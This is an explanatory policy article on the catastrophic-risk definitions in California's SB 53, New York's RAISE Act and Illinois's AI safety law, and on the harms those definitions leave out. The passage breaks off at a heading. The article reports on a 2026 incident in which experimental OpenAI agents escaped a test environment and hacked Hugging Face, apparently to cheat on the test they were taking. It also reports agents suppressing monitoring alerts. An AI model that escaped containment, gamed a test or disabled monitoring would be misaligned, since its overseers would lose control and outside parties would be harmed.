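# Advanced-AI risks outside the harm categories of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

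## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act count as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest AI developers to assess how their models might cause a disaster, publish how they manage that risk, and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law bans the release of a model for being dangerous.

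The two laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that is far narrower than the everyday phrase suggests. It covers mass casualties or enormous property losses that result from a single event, through a few kinds of conduct by an AI model. Several risks that worry AI researchers fit this definition badly, and how far the laws cover them depends mostly on its wording. Someone could use AI to deceive or manipulate people on a vast scale. AI systems could take over the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps in a self-reinforcing loop called recursive self-improvement. A company or government could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Or people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, which is called gradual disempowerment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie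 Endowment for International Peace, lists recursive self-improvement among the problems that California will still need to address.

### Who must do what

The laws apply to developers of a "frontier model", a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53's text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run ends. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft of the bill set that threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The group is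 small. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to SB 53 or comparable European rules.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

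Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies in response, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

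A frontier developer of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 protects certain employees who report safety concerns.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have publication and reporting duties, but they face no civil penalty for violating them. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) points to a similar gap in New York's law, which prohibits all frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce the ban against smaller ones.

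### The definition, element by element

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. Three exclusions narrow the definition further.

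SB 53 requires the conduct and the scale of harm to occur together, which summaries often miss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items, as if any one were enough. On that reading, a model that evaded its user's control for a minute and did no damage would meet the definition.

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or set a probability threshold for either. In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable risk is roughly one that a reasonable developer could anticipate, and a material risk is one with a more than trivial chance of occurring. A risk can qualify before any harm has happened. New York's original text was stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial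 factor" in the harm. The amended RAISE Act contains neither condition.

The risk may come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Under the statute, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but giving it to outside testers does not count. Because the definition of catastrophic risk also covers development, storage and use, it includes risks that arise before any customer has access to the model, such as theft of the stored weights, or harm the model does during training or while the company's own staff are using it. This matters a good deal for AI that automates AI research, since that work can happen entirely inside a company.

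"Materially contribute" sets a fairly low bar for causation. A developer's release of a model meets it if the model's help made a real difference to a terrorist's attack, even though the terrorist did far more by choosing the target, buying the equipment and releasing the pathogen.

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, and a total of 51 is enough to meet the harm threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen digital assets presumably count alongside wrecked buildings. A separate clause excludes any loss in the value of equity, so even a severe crash in share prices cannot reach the billion-dollar property threshold by itself. Other harms, such as voters losing trust in an election or the public losing the ability to tell true reports from false ones, add nothing to either total unless people also get hurt or lose property.

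The single-incident requirement may narrow the definition more than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose that a model, running unsupervised, swindles 100,000 people out of $15,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretense is among the kinds of conduct listed. The Attorney General could argue that the whole campaign was a single incident, and the developer could answer that each victim suffered a separate theft. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident" alone, so the text does not settle the matter. Harm that accumulates over years, through many people's use of many models, clearly does not meet the requirement.

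The list of conduct contains three harm categories. One covers a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This category applies however closely a human directs the model.

Another category covers what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, so fraud is covered, but no other crimes count, which leaves out bribery, incitement and election offences. Oddly, an attack on a hospital network falls in this category if a model carries it out by itself, but not if a gang steers the model through it step by step, because people are then supervising the conduct.

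The remaining entry is evading the control of the developer or the user. It is the least specific of the three, since it names no crime or technique. The evasion only has to be capable of leading to harm on the statutory scale. Some accounts add further conditions. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the evasion must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but that wording comes from a different provision, the definition of a critical safety incident.

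The most practical exclusion covers information in a model's output that the public could already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than in the output of a foundation model. Foundation models are the broader class of general-purpose AI models that includes frontier models. A textbook or journal article therefore qualifies as a source, but a rival's chatbot does not, so developers cannot rely on the exclusion just because their competitors' models provide the same dangerous information.

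The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion does not cover states, foreign governments, private companies, or unlawful activity by federal agencies. The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main test already requires a material contribution.

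### Which duties depend on the definition

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to catastrophic risks. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing those risks, so the framework's thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments don't have to cover any others. The same is true of the risk summaries in a large developer's transparency reports and the summaries of internal-use risk that it sends to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company publishes about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with its own framework. A large frontier developer therefore doesn't breach any of these provisions by failing to examine whether its model could swing an election.

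That matters more in a law of this type than in a list of prohibitions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law has them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to generate evidence for later policy while nobody knows how fast AI will develop. The law produces no such evidence about risks outside the definition, so legislators deciding whether to act on those risks have to find it elsewhere.

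Incident reporting is a partial exception, because two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury. The other is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Injury to one person is enough in either case. The two kinds that do depend on the definition are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

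*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), a study of when an AI incident should trigger an international response, found that only the deception trigger applies before anyone has confirmed harm. The study cites the version of these terms in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage after a theft of weights, but the finding holds for the reporting duty too. A developer does not have to report a theft of a model's weights under this heading if nobody has yet been harmed.

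SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on its definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. It protects only a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It also covers only two kinds of disclosure: that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. It would therefore protect a safety researcher who reports a dangerous capability for building pathogens, but not a colleague who reports that the company is quietly tuning its model to shift users' political opinions. The colleague would be protected only if the company had also broken one of SB 53's rules, for example by lying about its framework. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to both employees.

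SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but refers to a foundation model where the rest of the law refers to a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore raise concerns about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The kinds of conduct and the harm threshold stay the same.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

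### New York and Illinois

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same harm threshold, single-incident requirement, harm categories, exclusions and equity clause as SB 53. It also defines frontier model, large frontier developer and critical safety incident the same way.

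The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm" for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amendment of March 2026 replaced that article with the current one, but many summaries still give the old threshold of 100 deaths. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, shows that the amendment also removed a yearly independent audit, a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns.

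The remaining differences between the two laws are mostly administrative. The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large frontier developers must file a statement with that office naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years, and share the cost of running the scheme. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

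The office can also make rules, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency, and from 2028 its yearly report must include any changes to the law that it recommends. Its power to implement the statute probably doesn't extend to rewriting a definition the legislature enacted, so the office could more easily ask for more detail about catastrophic risk than add a new kind of risk.

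Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The bill text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a common regulatory template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on all three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that their shared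 approach of mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. However, a compliance audit checks a developer against the duties the law already imposes, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk limits the audit too.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
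| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
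| Highest civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

### Two cases

A person with some laboratory training might ask a publicly available frontier model to help him release a dangerous virus in a crowded railway station. The model might explain how to obtain the virus, diagnose why his cultures keep dying, and suggest a way to spread the virus through the air.

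A developer could foresee this kind of misuse, since it is the standard example in the field. The risk arises from deployment, and it is material if the model has the ability. The model's help contributes materially because the cultures would have kept dying without it. A release in a crowded station could easily kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it would count as one incident. Expert-level assistance with a biological weapon is on the list. Of the exclusions, only the one for public information could apply, and only if the same troubleshooting advice were available in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a published manual. Otherwise, the risk is catastrophic in the statutory sense. A large frontier developer must then set a threshold for this capability, test against it, apply safeguards and summarise the results before any attack has taken place.

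In another hypothetical case, a political operative uses the same model in the last week before a close election to write tens of thousands of messages, each tailored to its recipient. The messages spread false rumours that polling stations have moved and that one candidate is seriously ill, and enough people stay at home to change the result.

This risk too is foreseeable and material, it arises from deployment, and the model clearly contributes to it. But nobody has died or lost property, so the harm threshold is not met. The harm comes from tens of thousands of separate messages, so it is doubtful that they count as a single incident. The conduct is also not on the list, because the model has not helped with a weapon, made a cyberattack or committed any of the named crimes, and it has done what its user told it to do. The exclusions are therefore irrelevant, and the developer does not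 have to assess this risk, publish anything about it or report it afterwards.

The biological case passes every test and the election case fails several, but a risk falls outside the laws if it fails even one, and it matters which one. If one of the rumours set off a riot that killed 60 people, the election case would meet the casualty threshold, arguably in a single incident. It would still fall outside the laws, because spreading rumours at a user's request is not among the kinds of conduct they list. The swindle of 100,000 people does involve listed conduct, theft by false pretense, and the only doubt is whether losses spread so widely can count as one incident. If the same unsupervised model had stolen $900 million from a single bank, the theft would clearly be one incident, but the sum would be too small.

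A legislature would need different amendments to cover these cases. Adding election manipulation to the harm categories would cover the riot, but not the original election case, because no one was hurt and no property was lost. To cover that case, lawmakers would also have to count damage to an election as a harm in itself and find a way to measure it.

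## Why were the laws confined to a few severe harms, and how did that work in 2026?

The short list of harms in SB 53 and the RAISE Act resulted from two years of bargaining. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill covered a wider range of harms and imposed much stricter duties. Legislators narrowed its successor, SB 53, shortly before they passed it, and New York then rewrote its law to match. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems, and the state considered the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold.

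### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 listed four kinds of "critical harms". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human doing the same thing would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was any other grave harm to public safety and security of comparable severity.

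The catch-all would have let officials argue that the bill covered risks nobody had thought to list. Its reach is unclear because the bill did not define comparable severity and no court ever interpreted the clause. An AI-enabled armed coup would probably have qualified. A stolen election without violence is less certain, because the clause referred to public safety and security. A slow loss of human influence over decades would have been even harder to attribute to any one model.

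Developers had good reason to dislike an open-ended clause in the definition, because strict requirements and large penalties depended on it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, the earlier bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules on which models the bill covered. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences.

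The bill also divided Wiener's own party. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it, an unusual intervention in a state bill.

In his veto message, which the committee reproduces, Newsom said little about the list of harms. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53 was an odd response to these objections, because it still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which Newsom had criticised,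 while its list of harms is shorter in most respects than the vetoed bill's.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting adverse events. It takes no position on any particular bill and does not recommend a narrow list of harms. It argues that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. It does not cover some subjects, including the effect of AI on jobs and the full range of ways people can misuse it.

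SB 53's scope comes more from marginal risk, a test the committee took from the report. Under this test, legislators should ask whether AI models create risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee argues that every harm on SB 53's list passes. A search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, for example, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. A large cyberattack used to need a skilled programmer, but a model can now find the weaknesses and write the code.

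The marginal-risk test does not obviously rule out the risks that the bill omits. It could have justified including manipulation, for example, because a search engine cannot hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters. The committee's own analysis describes several of the omitted risks at some length. It cites research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, warns that manipulation at scale could undermine democratic institutions, and quotes a textbook on how those who control powerful AI might use it to suppress dissent. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes none of these dangers.

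Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new provisions as drawing on the working group's recommendations. On 5 September, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, legislators amended it again to meet its opponents' concerns. According to the committee, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and ended the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments for models in internal use and could instead send confidential summaries to the state.

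Two of the September changes matter most here. One merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. If a law defines a capability separately, legislators can attach duties to it whatever the likely death toll. After the merger, a capability counts only as part of a definition that includes the harm threshold. The other change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The committee calls the result "a very light-touch approach".

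Lobbying is at least part of the reason the laws cover only a few severe harms. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53. At the September hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what was politically possible in California after the rejection of SB 1047's stronger provisions.

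New York's law changed in a similar way, but later. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had no catch-all, but it covered any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. It also required developers to report autonomous model behaviour that no user had requested if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Hochul presented the agreed changes as creating a common benchmark with California, and the amendment of March 2026 replaced these clauses with California's.

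| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Crimes by a model with little or no human oversight | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
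| Evading control as a harm category | No | No | Yes |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | No | No |
| Must developers report autonomous misbehaviour before anyone is hurt? | Yes, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Yes, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Only if the model deceives its developer and catastrophic risk rises materially |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No |

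The current laws are broader than the older texts in some respects. They list evading control, which neither older text did, and their casualty threshold is lower than in New York's first version. But a model that caused a disaster by bribing officials on its own could have fallen under either older text, and it does not clearly fall under the current laws.

### The case for a short list

Supporters of the narrow definition argue that a company needs to know in advance what the law requires of it. "More than 50 people" is clearer than "comparable severity", and a prosecutor cannot stretch it to cover the latest public fear. This was a serious objection to SB 1047's catch-all, because that bill could have stopped a release, but it is a weaker objection to a disclosure law. A developer that misjudges a vague clause in a law like SB 53 may publish an assessment the law didn't require, or pay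 a fine for omitting one it did, but the state does not block its product. The existing definition is also less certain than it looks, despite its numbers, because SB 53 leaves "incident", "foreseeable" and "material" undefined.

Deaths and monetary losses are also easier to measure than damage to an election or lost political influence, which have no agreed unit. Developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so they have results to disclose. However, SB 53's main duties apply before any harm occurs. A developer deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk therefore has to estimate how bad an attack might be, which takes almost as much judgement as estimating the effects of manipulation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and say policymakers should be able to change the metric as well as the number,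 but SB 53's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

A list of concrete harms may also attract people who disagree about where AI is going. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts differ on how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and on whether and when anyone could build it. A legislator who doubts AGI is possible can still vote for a law against AI-assisted nerve gas. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

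The list does not follow that principle very closely. In 2025, the committee counted deepfakes and job displacement among the risks that had already had real effects. It placed loss of human control over AI among the less established risks, still "the subject of ongoing scientific inquiry and debate". Yet the law covers evading control and omits deepfakes in elections. Potential severity seems to have counted for more than evidence, and by that standard some of the omitted risks arguably belong on the list.

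Another problem with waiting for demonstrated harm is that companies may conceal the evidence. The working group compared AI companies with tobacco firms, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and the committee cites this history as a reason for compulsory disclosure. SB 53 requires no such disclosure about political manipulation, so that risk could continue to seem hypothetical because a company that could demonstrate it had not disclosed what it knew.

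The last common argument for the narrow scope is the burden on companies. Every additional category means more tests, staff time and legal review. That burden is real, but the heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers, some of which already study risks beyond the statutory list. A stronger version of the argument is that a company required to assess every risk may assess none of them well. Critics reply that SB 53 requires too little even within its scope. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on whistleblowers, the press and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

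Another possible argument for a narrow scope is that a law describing AGI as a source of decisive economic or military power might persuade governments and investors that AGI is worth racing for. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) argues more generally that drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that describing AI development as a race could help to start one, and that developers in a race would have an incentive to cut corners on safety. Neither work is about disclosure laws, and the committee does not use this argument to explain SB 53's scope.

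The argument was a weak reason to keep the laws narrow by 2026. The committee's analysis had already discussed an AGI that might create its own successor, and leading companies were openly pursuing automated AI research, so a rival government would have learned little new from one more clause in a California statute. The argument is stronger as advice on drafting. Lawmakers can require companies to assess whether their models could help someone seize power, and can do so without declaring that whoever builds AGI first will win.

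### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

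The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected, but acknowledged in a 26 August report that the models had also compromised part of its research infrastructure.

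The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's later lawsuit, gives a less reassuring account, in which OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources. The complaint also describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

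### Why the incident may not have been reportable

The conduct in the attack matched two of SB 53's three harm categories, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and had evaded their developer's control. Pho reports that the state nevertheless said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason lies in how the law defines the four kinds of critical safety incident.

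OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Even if the agents had destroyed every file on the platform, the attack would not have qualified under this clause without an injury. The clause on model weights has the same condition, and the known target at Hugging Face was the answers to a test, not model weights. Property losses count only under the clause on catastrophic risks that have materialised, where the threshold is $1 billion, far more than any loss from access to five datasets.

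The remaining clause, on deception, does not require harm, but its conditions are open to dispute. A model can defeat a control by breaking out of a closed environment without deceiving anyone. The clause exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, and the models were undergoing one designed to measure their hacking skill, which does not obviously qualify. The clause also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company seems to provide it, since the next target might be a hospital or a power grid, but OpenAI could reply that the attack revealed a weak test environment rather than a new danger.

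The state's reading is therefore defensible on three of the four clauses but debatable on deception. A later case may fit the deception clause better. According to Boone (2026), in the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Because OpenAI was using those agents internally, the exception for tests would be harder to invoke.

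Before the September 2025 amendments, some kinds of incident did not require actual harm. New York's original text came closer to covering the attack, because the agents had acted autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. The amended RAISE Act uses California's definition, so its shorter deadline would not matter for an incident like this one.

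SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. This could help when a victim notices an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did here. But the channel uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, and the office does not have to review the public's reports. Its first yearly summary, due by 1 January 2027, covers only critical safety incidents that it has reviewed. The summary could therefore omit the most prominent loss of control of 2026, even though the law was intended to generate evidence about AI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential.

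SB 53 may still have applied to the attack, because a large frontier developer's other duties apply whether or not an incident is reportable. If OpenAI broke promises in its framework, the Attorney General could seek penalties under the law even though nobody was injured.

### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

According to Pho, Wiener believes the state made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over the original draft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its safety duties would have applied before training began. That supports his view on reporting, but it doesn't show that the bill would have prevented the attack. Prevention would have depended on how well OpenAI carried out its protocols.

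OpenAI soon asked for a stronger law. On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quoted the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law. The request weakens the claim that large developers cannot bear a heavier burden, though OpenAI also had its reputation to repair, and industry-wide rules would bind its competitors too. On 7 December 2026, more than three months after the request, California legislators introduced bills to widen the law.

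The state was meanwhile using other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The press release announcing the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

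The front page of the complaint lists two legal grounds, neither of them SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer has to bear the consequences of OpenAI's experiments.

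Both grounds avoid the obstacles in SB 53 because neither has a harm threshold or a list of harm categories. The state can also combine many incidents into one pattern, which SB 53's single-incident requirement makes difficult. It can ask for more than money, and Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

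Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff treat breaches of other statutes as unlawful practices, so a case of this type could still involve SB 53's duties.

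OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. But the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, as quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

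That dispute shows why a reporting duty is useful. General consumer and nuisance law let California act after a widely publicised attack, but the state had to open an investigation and demand documents from a company that had become its opponent. If SB 53 had required companies to report each loss of control, the Office of Emergency Services would have been entitled to learn of incidents within 15 days of their discovery, including the many that OpenAI never made public. With a wider duty, the office might receive a great many reports of trivial escapes. Legislators could limit these by requiring prompt reports only when a model reaches systems outside the company.

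### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or minimum monetary loss.

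The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds reporting deadlines. A developer should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. An intrusion into another company's servers by hundreds of agents would fit that description far more easily than any of SB 53's four clauses.

The Act might not apply to OpenAI in this case, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. SB 53 has no such exemption for experimental models, since it expressly covers a developer's internal use.

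## Could large-scale manipulation fall under either law?

Large-scale manipulation usually falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists manipulation among the kinds of conduct it covers. The main exception is manipulation that takes people's money, since both laws list theft by false pretense. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, AI agents did things that SB 53 lists, but the harm was too small to meet the definition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, groups manipulation with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons as malicious uses of AI. Both state laws cover the attacks and the weapons.

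### Manipulation, persuasion, fraud and misinformation

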